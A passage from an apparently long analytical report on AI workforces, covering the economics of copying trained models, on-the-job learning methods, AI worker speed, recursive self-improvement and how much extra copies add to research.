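A company can train an AI model once and run many copies of it. Doubling the number of copies takes twice the chips but no more training, so the training cost per worker halves, whereas a country that wants twice as many doctors has to pay for twice as many medical educations. The company can also copy its best model, which makes every worker as good as the best one. Because all the copies run on the same weights (the numbers that make up the model), what one copy learns can in principle be passed to the rest.

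AI companies already benefit from shared training and from copying their best models. It is harder to put what a copy learns at work back into the model, and most of the evidence on this comes from small experiments published in 2026.

### Twice the chips, four times the output

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how much an AI workforce gains when one training run serves every copy. Let T be the compute used to train a model, I the compute used to run it, and f(T, I) its output, such as lines of code of a certain quality. The result depends on two assumptions.

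One is that twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much:

f(T, I) = g(T) · I

Here g(T) is the output from each unit of inference compute, which depends on how much training the model has had.

The other assumption is that developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. If they divide training compute by some factor x, they can keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by x^c:

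f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c)

If c = 1, a model with a tenth of the training needs ten times as much inference compute to do the same work. If c = 0.5, it needs only about three times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though they stress that the figure is very uncertain.

Developers can trade training costs against running costs in several ways. They can spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, either by training a small model for longer than usual or by training it on the output of a larger one. They can also spend less on training and more on running the model, by letting a weaker model reason at length or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best.

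The trade-off holds for any x, so set x equal to T. Training compute then falls to 1, and

f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c) = g(1) · I · T^c

Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I · T^c. An owner with twice as many chips can double both I and T, which multiplies output by 2 · 2^c. With c = 1, that is a factor of four (with c = 0.5 it would be about 2.8). Epoch AI's example starts from a model with 10^26 FLOP of each kind:

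| | Training compute | Inference compute | Total compute | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10^26 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1 |
| Twice the copies | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| Twice the training | 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| Twice both | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 |

Human economies can also have increasing returns, because more people make more discoveries. An AI workforce benefits in the same way, and it also benefits from training one worker and copying it, which people can't do.

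The 25-fold yearly growth of the AI workforce already includes this gain, because *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the rule that doubling effective training compute halves running costs, which means c = 1. If c were 0.5, a tenfold rise in effective training compute would cut running costs only about threefold.

The pace of discovery may also increase by less than output does. For example, if research labour quadruples and the parallelisation exponent λ is 0.5, the pace of discovery only doubles.

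### Where the trade-off ends

Setting x equal to T describes a model trained with a single operation, which could do nothing. In practice, training compute can be traded against inference compute over a few orders of magnitude, and Erdil and Besiroglu show that this is enough. A company that keeps adding chips can increase both together, so the ratio between them need not change much. As long as the trade-off works for ratios within some fixed range, multiplying both by a suitable factor h still multiplies output by h^(1+c).

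The gain runs out eventually because every product takes some minimum amount of computation. If each doubling of the chips quadrupled output forever, the computation per token would eventually fall far below one operation, which is too little to produce an original token. So every task must have a point beyond which more training brings no meaningful improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu expect increasing returns for "some number of doublings" and don't estimate how many. The limit is probably close for sorting emails and much further away for research.

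Until then, the gain raises the growth rate of AI labour as well as its level. If a company triples both kinds of compute every year and c = 1, its AI labour grows ninefold a year, but only threefold once extra training stops helping. Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a simplified economy in which AI workers make the chips and growth keeps accelerating, but that acceleration depends on more than a shared training run.

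### Copying the best worker

Employers have to hire people of differing ability, and in research ability varies very widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although people vary only modestly in brain size and years of education.

Suppose one member of a hundred-person research team is 100 times as productive as each of the others. If each of the others produces one unit of work, the team produces 199 units, 100 of which come from the best member. A hundred copies of that member would produce 10,000 units, about fifty times as much as the team.

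This is probably too generous. Some of a star researcher's output comes from having the best students and equipment, or from reaching an idea a month before a rival, and copying the researcher would not multiply these advantages. A hundred copies may also pursue the same idea. "The best" here means the best available model, which may be worse than an average specialist at parts of the job.

Copying the best worker raises the quality of the workforce once (a level effect). After that, the workforce improves only when the best worker improves, but each improvement reaches every copy at once. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a copy of the newest version of a digital mind can immediately replace a deleted one and starts fully formed. If universities found a much better way to teach physics, and physicists worked for forty years, some physicists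 trained the old way would still be working almost forty years later. A company can move its whole AI workforce to a new model in the week the model is released, if the model passes the company's tests.

### Slow learners

A common objection is that AI systems learn far less efficiently than people. A language model trains on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet people still learn many new tasks with much less practice. If every AI worker needed that training separately, AI labour would be prohibitively expensive.

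But a company pays for the training only once. Take a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the median estimate of 7 million AI workers at OpenAI. The training comes to

5 × 10^26 ÷ 7,000,000 ≈ 7 × 10^19 FLOP per worker

Epoch AI's count used a figure of 10^15 operations a second for the brain. At that rate, a person's brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations by the age of 18. Common estimates for a human upbringing range from 10^23 to 10^24, so each AI worker's share of the training is roughly 1,400 to 14,000 times smaller. This is only an illustration, because the size of the run and the number of workers come from different companies, and the figure for the brain is uncertain.

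The gap remains under some less favourable assumptions. With 400,000 workers, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, each worker's share rises to about 10^21 FLOP, but the human figure is still 80 to 800 times larger. A model may also be out of date after a year, whereas people can use an education for forty. Spread over forty years, a human upbringing takes 2.5 × 10^21 to 2.5 × 10^22 operations per year of work, which is 35 to 350 times the AI worker's original share. The 5 × 10^26 figure excludes the experiments and abandoned runs behind each model, but the gap is large enough to allow for some of that extra computation.

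Training one worker and copying it makes up for inefficient learning only when many workers use the skill. Millions of AI workers may need to know the programming language Python, but perhaps three need to know one insurer's forty-year-old billing system. Learning that system takes far less computation than a full training run, but that computation is spread over only three workers, so inefficient learning matters much more.

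The job may also supply too few examples, and more chips can't fix that. Suppose a certain machine fault occurs three times a year in each factory. An engineer might learn to recognise it from one case. A model that needs thirty cases would have to wait ten years in one factory. If copies of the model worked in a thousand factories and pooled their cases, they would have thirty in about four days. Pooling could make up for slow learning, but only if the copies can share what they learn across factories.

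### Keeping notes

Today, a copy usually learns nothing permanent from its work. It can use the text in its context, but its weights stay fixed, and the context is gone when the task ends.

One remedy is to have the copies keep notes. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this in *Learning on the Job*, using simulated conversations with bank customers. The AI agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. Leading models succeed about 25 per cent of the time. Even when the relevant documents are already in the prompt, the best models succeed only about 40 per cent of the time, so knowing the job takes more than access to the company's documents.

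In the experiment, the agent tried each of 97 tasks four times, and after every attempt it could write a short rule into a shared memory that it could search later. When the agent used the model Mistral Large and was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without the memory. When it was also given the correct steps after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times that of the agent without the memory, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the other agent had never solved. With these corrections, the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent.

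Models also benefited from each other's notes. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points by reading Claude Sonnet 5's notes, and Sonnet gained about 7 points from Mistral's. These results are encouraging, but the tasks were repeated and the corrections contained the right answers, so much of the gain may come from looking up problems the system had already seen. Much office work also involves repeated problems. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. They cite another project, MemCollab, which found that giving one model's notes to another without adapting them can make the second model perform worse than it would with no notes.

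An agent that relies on written notes also has to decide each time to search them, and everything it reads makes its input longer, so a given set of chips can run fewer copies.

### Changing the weights

The alternative is to train the lesson into the model, so that every future copy starts with it. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys abilities the model already had.

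O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured this by teaching a small model twenty invented facts one at a time. One was that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of the questions about the first nineteen if the training for each fact had repeated the same statement in two formats, and 46 per cent if it had used 24 varied examples.

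In a separate test, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. The model correctly answered 8 or 9 per cent of questions about the first fact when they taught the later ten by repetition, and 44 to 48 per cent when they used varied examples. How they had taught the first fact made little difference. If thousands of copies are meant to improve one model, a badly prepared lesson from one copy could therefore damage what others have already contributed.

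Forgetting in these experiments was often incomplete. When the model could no longer answer any question about a fact it had been taught by repetition, it still typically kept 69 per cent of the increase in probability that training had given the original statement. Some trace of the fact remained in the weights, but the model couldn't use it to answer questions.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a method in which a model teaches itself. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's output. In self-distillation both are the same model, but the "teacher" has a worked example in its prompt and the "student" does not. On one set of tasks, adding the example raised the model's success rate from 42 to 100 per cent. Training then pushes the student's answers towards the teacher's, so that the student can eventually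 do the tasks without the example.

With self-distillation, a single model learned in turn to answer chemistry questions, use software tools and reason about medicine, without getting worse at the earlier skills. Under ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a set of examples), each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught a model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. After self-distillation, it answered 89 per cent of questions completely correctly, compared with 80 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 91 per cent when it had the right article in its prompt. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and did not entirely prevent the loss of earlier abilities.

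The advantage of self-distillation may depend on the task and on the method it is compared with. O'Neill and colleagues tried several versions on their sequence of facts, and the best version kept 31 per cent, against 46 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. They were adding twenty separate facts to a smaller model, and a method that works for three skills may not work for hundreds of small updates.

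It is also unclear how these results carry over to the largest models. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion, so this kind of learning may work better in larger models. A leading model such as Kimi K2.6 has about seventy times as many weights as the largest one they tested. However, *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system for learning from feedback after release, cites a 2025 finding by Luo and colleagues that forgetting gets worse as language models grow.

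Other methods protect old knowledge by storing new knowledge separately. In October 2026, Google Research described a model that regularly stops taking input and "sleeps". According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model moves recent information into previously dormant weights, then practises on examples it generates itself. As it learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another, its performance on the earlier ones hardly fell.

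Researchers at Georgia Tech trained Google's Gemma 3 on news articles, questions and sample answers that another language model had written about invented events. Inc. Russia reports that this raised Gemma 3's accuracy to 79 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for an existing method. For exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, looking them up still worked better than training.

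Most of these experiments add lessons to one model in a fixed order. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes related work closer to what an AI workforce would need, in which a system repeatedly extracts general lessons from records of past tasks and trains them into the weights. For now, a company can probably combine the approaches by keeping details that change often in notes and retraining the model on skills that many copies use.

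### Sharing weights and sharing words

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that digital systems can share knowledge much better than people do. One brain can't copy another's connections, so a student has to learn by imitating what a teacher says and does, which is slow. Identical copies of a digital model can each train on different data, compute how their weights should change, and then all apply the average of the changes, so each copy learns from all the data. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

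CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes an interview in which Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits of information when they average their weights. A Stellar Moments summary of one of his talks gives roughly 100 bits for a spoken sentence, but only a billion bits for sharing weights. If the trillion-bit figure is right, two people exchanging a sentence every five seconds would need about 1,600 years to share as much information.

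These numbers compare the capacity of two channels, not the amount of knowledge that gets through. O'Neill and colleagues used an update of millions of numbers to teach their model a single sentence, and the model often couldn't use the fact later. The original model, with the same sentence in its prompt, answered 91 per cent of questions correctly, under more lenient marking. Language is still an excellent way to share a single fact. Sharing weights should have a bigger advantage for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging which of two proofs looks more promising.

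Hinton's description fits how companies train large models. Many groups of chips process different data at the same time and combine their changes after each small step, so the copies stay identical. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a South Korean commentary, objects that models already in use do not work this way and learn mostly when the developer trains a new version. If copies on different servers did learn separately, one might raise a weight that another lowered, and it is not obvious how to combine the two changes.

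The objection seems right about today's products but is weaker as a claim about what is possible. The developer can gather records from many copies and train the model on all of them together, which avoids merging separately trained weights. Sharing what the copies learn then takes as long as collecting the records, retraining the model and testing it again. That is much slower than the instant sharing Hinton describes, but probably faster than training a new generation of people.

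### Firms staffed by copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes furthest in imagining what these advantages would do together. His essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Erdil and Besiroglu, assumes that AI systems can do basically anything a person can. Patel says he is only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms would work.

He imagines a firm copying its best engineer a million times, with all the judgement and unwritten knowledge that now take years to acquire. It would also copy whole teams known to work well together. A central AI in the role of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would send out specialised copies of itself to review every piece of code and answer every customer. It would then absorb what they had learned through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal signals or precise changes to the weights. Because such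 a firm could copy its own culture and methods, successful firms could reproduce in a way human firms cannot.

Some of this already happens. Companies run many copies of one model, and they train small specialised models on the output of large ones. Patel says one more copy of a top engineer would cost "pennies". That is true of copying the file, but the chips needed to run it cost more.

The merging is much more speculative. Patel expects almost no miscommunication between copies and no conflict between the goals of the firm and its workers, but nobody has shown either in a working organisation. He also acknowledges in a footnote that it may be better for copies to keep communicating in tokens, because compressing a thought into a short message forces the sender to work out what matters.

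There is early evidence that precise changes to a model's weights are possible. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra had edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights, raising its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). Two weeks later another group reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited its own weights and, in the best of eight sessions, raised its score on a set of maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

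Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* adds that Astra was fixing a known fault in models thousands of times smaller than itself. Writing a month's experience of running a hospital into a large model would be much harder.

Patel expects firms to guard what their copies learn. If anyone can rent an excellent AI engineer, a carmaker's advantage lies in things like the millions of hours of driving data behind its software. It has no reason to let that knowledge into a model its rivals also use. Copies would then pool what they learn only within each firm. A company with a thousand factories could still collect thirty cases of a rare fault in four days, but a company with one factory would have to wait ten years.

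## How much faster than a person can an AI worker get things done?

Speed can mean at least three things for an AI worker. Generation speed is the number of tokens one copy produces per second. Task time is how long the copy takes to finish a piece of work, which also depends on how many tokens the work needs. Project time is how long a large piece of work takes from its start until somebody can use the result, including time spent waiting for tests, machines and other people. Leading models generate tokens at several times the speed of human thought, but they may be no faster at finishing a task, and project time can depend mostly on factors other than generation speed and task time.

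### Tokens per second

Epoch AI puts human thought at 380 words a minute, which is about 8 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis has published readings of 45 and 54 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at its highest setting. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. At 50 tokens a second, a leading model is about six times as fast as human thought.

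An AI worker's writing speed is hard to increase much because the model generates one token at a time. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model can't start on one until it has finished the last. For each token, the chips also have to read the model's weights from memory, which limits its speed. Spreading the model over more chips helps, since each chip then reads only part of the weights. But the chips have to exchange results for every token, and at some point the exchange adds more time than the faster reading saves. AI workers read far faster than they write, because the whole input is available from the start and the model can process thousands of its tokens at once.

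Serving many copies with each reading of the weights, which engineers call batching, raises total output but slows each copy down. Suppose a machine reads 8,000 gigabytes a second, each step requires 50 gigabytes of weights, and each copy's record of its own text adds one gigabyte:

| Copies served | Gigabytes read per step | Tokens a second, each copy | Tokens a second, all copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
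| 1 | 51 | 157 | 157 |
| 10 | 60 | 133 | 1,333 |
| 50 | 100 | 80 | 4,000 |
| 200 | 250 | 32 | 6,400 |

Going from 200 copies to 50 makes each copy 2.5 times as fast and costs three eighths of the total output. Going from 50 copies to one only doubles the speed again, and it costs 96 per cent of what was left. (Real machines also run into limits on arithmetic and communication, which this example leaves out.)

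Diffusion language models draft many tokens together and then revise them, instead of writing one token at a time. AI := Driven (2026) reports that the company Inception claims 1,009 tokens a second for its diffusion model Mercury 2, and that Artificial Analysis measured about 655. That is roughly 80 times the speed of human thought. But Mercury 2 is a cheap model built for quick responses, and it's unclear whether diffusion models can match the best models at hard research.

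### The price of faster service

Anthropic sells a "fast mode" that runs Claude Opus 5 at roughly 2.5 times its standard speed, or about 130 tokens a second. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* describes it as the same model with more compute for each request. Fast mode costs $50 per million output tokens. Adi (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, puts the standard price at $25 and the batch price at $12.50.

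The premium for speed has fallen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that the older Opus 4.6 offered the same 2.5-fold speedup at up to six times the standard price. By Opus 4.8, Anthropic was charging $50 per million output tokens in fast mode, twice the standard rate. Part of the fall could reflect a change in Anthropic's margins rather than its costs.

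A fast copy of Opus 5 produces 2.5 times as many tokens an hour as a standard copy, at twice the price per token, so it costs five times as much per hour to run. The budget for 1,000 standard copies pays for 200 fast ones, which together produce half as many tokens.

The smaller, faster workforce could still be better for research, because simultaneous workers duplicate and delay each other's work. If research consisted only of generating tokens, making every worker 2.5 times as fast would make discovery 2.5 times as fast, while having 2.5 times as many workers would multiply the pace by only 2.5^λ, where λ is the parallelisation exponent. With λ = 0.5, the 200 fast copies would make discoveries about 12 per cent faster than the 1,000 standard ones. The larger workforce would make discoveries faster if λ were above about 0.57.

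### From tokens to tasks

A model may generate tokens six times as fast as a person thinks, but it also uses more tokens to do the same work. An hour of human thought is only about 30,000 tokens, while GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million on METR's hour-long tasks. At 80 tokens a second, ten times the speed of thought, generating that many takes between 21 minutes and 3.5 hours. At the 50 tokens a second of the leading models above, it takes between 33 minutes and 5.6 hours, which is between just over half as long as the person takes and more than five times as long. Fast mode would bring the range down to between 13 minutes and 2.2 hours.

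This is a rough estimate. The token counts are for a 2025 model, and newer models may need more or fewer tokens. Epoch AI priced all the tokens as output, and any that were input would take much less time. A copy could also save time by handing parts of a task to other copies. But the estimate leaves out failed attempts and the time the model spends waiting for programs to run, which would make the work take longer.

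The same model can also take much longer on the same work at one setting than at another. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that Astra takes an average of 19.2 minutes per task at its highest setting on the Intelligence Index, a collection of tests. At the next setting down, the average is 9.4 minutes. Astra generates tokens at almost the same speed at both settings, so it writes about twice as many per task at the highest one, where its score rises from 55 to 57. These times include only token generation. There are no human times for these tasks, so the figures don't show how much faster Astra is than a person.

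An AI worker can also work around the clock, which gives it three times the hours of a person who works eight hours a day and 4.2 times the hours of a person who works a 40-hour week. At 50 tokens a second, the 800,000 to 8 million tokens in a day of human work take between 4.4 and 44 hours, so an AI worker running continuously does between about half a day and five and a half days of human work every 24 hours. The estimate of 7 million AI workers at OpenAI already includes these extra hours, because it is based on all the tokens that the chips produce day and night.

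### Waiting time

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to digital minds, was originally about running a program on several processors, but the arithmetic works for any job. If a fraction f of the original time runs n times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

A ten-week project might involve six weeks of thinking and writing and four weeks of waiting for tests, deliveries and approvals. If AI workers do the thinking and writing 50 times faster, that part takes less than a day. The project still takes 4.12 weeks, so it finishes about 2.4 times faster. Infinitely fast AI workers would raise that only to 2.5 times.

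| Share of the project that speeds up | 5 times faster | 50 times faster | Infinitely fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 34 | 100 |

When most of the time is waiting, it matters little whether an AI worker is five times as fast as a person or fifty.

In a 1988 reply to Amdahl, which Sotala cites, Gustafson argued that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems. The part of the work that can run in parallel grows, while the rest takes about as long as before. Similarly, an AI worker waiting for one experiment can analyse the last one more thoroughly or start another project. Waiting limits how soon each project can finish, but not how many projects can run at once, unless they need the same scarce equipment.

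### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once under his supervision to translate the 535,496 lines of code. The project took 11 days in May 2026, used 690 million output tokens, and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

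If he is right, the copies finished about 33 times sooner. Little, if any, of this gain came from each copy being faster than an engineer. At 2,000 hours a year, three engineers would have worked about 6,000 hours. If all 64 copies ran throughout, they worked nearly 17,000 hours, so each copy did only about a third as much per hour as an engineer. The 33-fold gain comes from having 21 times as many workers, each working more than four times as many hours, at about a third of the speed. Each copy was probably faster than this, since 64 was the peak number. Many of the copies were also checking work rather than writing it, as there were two reviewers for each writer.

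The token count agrees quite well with the estimates from METR's tasks. Dividing 690 million output tokens by 6,000 hours of human work gives 115,000 tokens per hour, which is near the bottom of GPT-5's range.

Writing the code took only a small part of the project's time. According to Sumner's log, the copies committed more than 750,000 lines in nine hours on 4 May. None of it worked yet. Over the following days, they worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then hundreds of failing test files. If the copies had written those lines instantly, the project would have ended about nine hours sooner.

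The output averaged only 11 tokens a second per copy over 64 copies and 11 days. Some of the shortfall must be because fewer copies were running at times, and some was because copies were waiting. One slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes, some tests took more than a minute each, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Early on, copies sharing files also began undoing each other's changes, and Sumner had to restrict the commands they could use.

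The conditions were very favourable. The old program defined what the new one should do, and Bun already had tests with more than a million checks that worked in either language. Few research projects have anything like this. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025. Nobody did the port by hand for comparison.

How long the project took also depends on what counts as finishing it. The 11-day figure runs to 14 May, when Sumner merged the new code into Bun's main version. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code began using it on 17 June, 45 days after the start. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on 19 July, 77 days after the start, that the new code had not yet appeared in an official release outside Bun's test channel. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed.

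### The speed explosion

AI workers might also use their speed to design faster computers, and then run on those. Chalmers calls this the speed explosion. He quotes a version that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996, which starts from the claim that "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Subjective time here is time as the designer experiences it, so a designer who thinks twice as fast gets through two subjective years in one calendar year. The argument has four premises:

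1. With human designers, computing speed doubles every two years.
2. AI systems as capable as those designers take over the whole of their work.
3. When computers become twice as fast, the AI designers think twice as fast.
4. Each doubling takes two subjective years of work and nothing else, however many doublings came before.

Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and the whole infinite series fits into four years.

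Chalmers credits the argument to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, but Solomonoff's own equations are about the number of machine researchers and not the speed of each. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with earlier symbols, they are

dN/dt = S · x

(dx/dt) ÷ x = k · N

N is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and starts at 1. S is spending on AI researchers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. The constant k is set so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years. More researchers make computing cheaper, which allows more AI researchers to be bought. When S = 0.1, the first year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price. N then becomes infinite after about 11 years, or after about 21 years with a tenth of that spending.

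Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point and expected growth of at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. In the notation of the idea production function, he assumed λ = 1 and β = 0, which means researchers never get in each other's way and ideas never get harder to find.

The speed explosion also assumes that ideas don't get harder to find, but it doesn't depend much on this assumption. Bloom and colleagues' figure of 18 times as many chip researchers over 45 years implies that each doubling took about 14 per cent more work than the one before. If the designers' speed doubles each time and the work grows by 14 per cent, each round takes 57 per cent as long as the last. The infinite series of rounds would still take about 4.6 years in total.

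Better computers may not make an AI designer work faster. Sotala points out that recent advances in computing have been increasingly parallel. A chip that does twice as much arithmetic per second but has the same memory speed can run more copies of an AI, though each copy writes at about the same speed as before. The result would be closer to Solomonoff's growing population than to a speed explosion.

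Human engineers also use the computers they design, but only as tools. In his later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asks how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. He thinks it would be badly wrong to expect progress to fall to its 1998 level. This suggests that past progress in chips did not depend in any simple way on the speed of the engineers' computers, so we can learn little from it about what would happen if the engineers themselves ran on computers.

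The most misleading assumption is that a doubling takes only thought. Sotala mentions the time needed to physically build the computers as a possible bottleneck. Suppose the first two-year round consists of 18 months of design and six months of manufacturing, and only the design time halves with each round. The rounds take 24 months, then 15, then 10.5, and get closer and closer to six months. Speed ends up doubling about every six months, which is extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite.

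Another objection, from a post by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, is that computers' chess ratings rose in a straight line for more than 30 years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. This seems to be a better objection to an intelligence explosion than to a speed explosion, a distinction Marcus Hutter draws in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a 2012 response to Chalmers. The chess record is evidence that extra computation improves play by less and less. But a speed explosion only requires the same work to be done faster, and a chess program can still find the same move in half the time on a computer that is twice as fast.

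Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 in his 1996 article, but he has since marked the article "obsolete" and, according to Chalmers, no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

### Delay in the loop

A fixed speed advantage raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, just as a one-time increase in the number of researchers would. If all research permanently runs 2.4 times faster and β = 1, technology ends up at 2.4 times the level it would otherwise have had. Speed alone would change the long-run growth rate only if the advantage kept increasing.

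If AI research improves the AI systems that do the research, it matters how long each improvement takes to feed back into the work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this feedback with a number R, the amount by which better AI raises the productivity of later research divided by the amount by which progress makes that research harder. The effect of an improvement grows from one round of development to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

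In Burtsev's basic model, faster research does not change R. It speeds up progress in both cases, and it makes the growth faster if R is already above 1, but only up to a point. An improvement has to pass through training, testing and release before it can help with the next one. Call this delay τ (tau). When research is very fast, the delay takes up nearly all of each round, and each round multiplies the effect by R. After t years there have been t/τ rounds, so the effect has grown by

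R^(t/τ)

which is a continuous growth rate of ln(R)/τ. If R = 2 and the delay is a year, the effect doubles every year, even if the researchers think a million times faster than people. Halving the delay makes it double every six months.

Delays vary widely between improvements. Better instructions for an AI worker can be in use the same day, while a new model takes months to train and test, and a new chip may have to wait for a factory. The value of R matters too. If R is only 1.1 and the delay is a year, the effect of an improvement takes more than seven years to double, and for much of that time it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. Burtsev notes that tests of AI research ability don't yet measure how much an improvement raises the productivity of later AI development.

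## Does adding copies help as much as adding people?

Running fifty copies of a model is much easier than making one copy fifty times faster. But fifty copies, like fifty people, rarely finish a piece of research fifty times sooner than one. The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how much extra simultaneous workers add. It could be higher for copies than for people, because copies may be easier to coordinate, or lower, because they tend to think alike.

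### Duplicated work and waiting

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can double its output by doing the same thing twice. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output. If two teams make the same discovery, the second paper adds almost nothing.

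Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers cover about 9.6 different ideas and twenty cover about 18, so doubling the team nearly doubles progress. A hundred researchers cover about 63 ideas and two hundred cover about 87, so this doubling adds only 37 per cent. λ is 0.93 for the first doubling and 0.45 for the second. Researchers who talk to one another can divide up the ideas and avoid most of this duplication, but they too run out of ideas once the team reaches 100.

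Some steps also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to this problem, using the number of AI agents instead of their speed. If a tenth of a task depends on one person's judgement, adding agents can make it at most ten times faster.

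Larger teams spend more time communicating. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 100 has 4,950.

### How much depends on λ

With 50 times as many workers, research goes about 3.2 times faster if λ is 0.3 and about 15 times faster if λ is 0.7. To make research ten times faster, a company would need 27 times as many workers at λ = 0.7, but more than 2,000 times as many at λ = 0.3.

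Nobody has a reliable estimate of λ for people. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains, λ is hard to separate from β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When each researcher achieves less than before, there may be too many researchers, or the easy discoveries may have gone. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year and productivity by 1.25 per cent, the ratio λ/β is about 0.31. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.2 fits these figures, but so does a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.96. Kremer's population data gave a λ of 1.2, while some rival theories of growth put it close to zero.

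*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a decade in which research labour grows fivefold every year, and finds that productivity rises about 50-fold. Applying the formula for the pace of discovery to the same decade shows how much the answer depends on λ, even when λ/β stays the same:

| λ | β | Rise in productivity over the decade | Equivalent years at the old rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
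| 1 | 3.2 | 48-fold | 310 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 33-fold | 280 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 15-fold | 220 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 4.3-fold | 120 |

A low λ removes most of the gain, but a decade with more than a century's worth of progress would still be extraordinary.

λ may also fall as the workforce grows. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use 0.7 for an AI company that grows from 800 to 4,000 staff, and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. On these values, the second expansion speeds up research about as much as the first, although it adds about 61 times as many workers. The values are judgements, not measurements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests one reason for such a fall, which is that a fast-growing AI workforce might take on the tasks that are easiest to divide first. The remaining tasks would then benefit less from more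 workers.

### A limit on useful researchers

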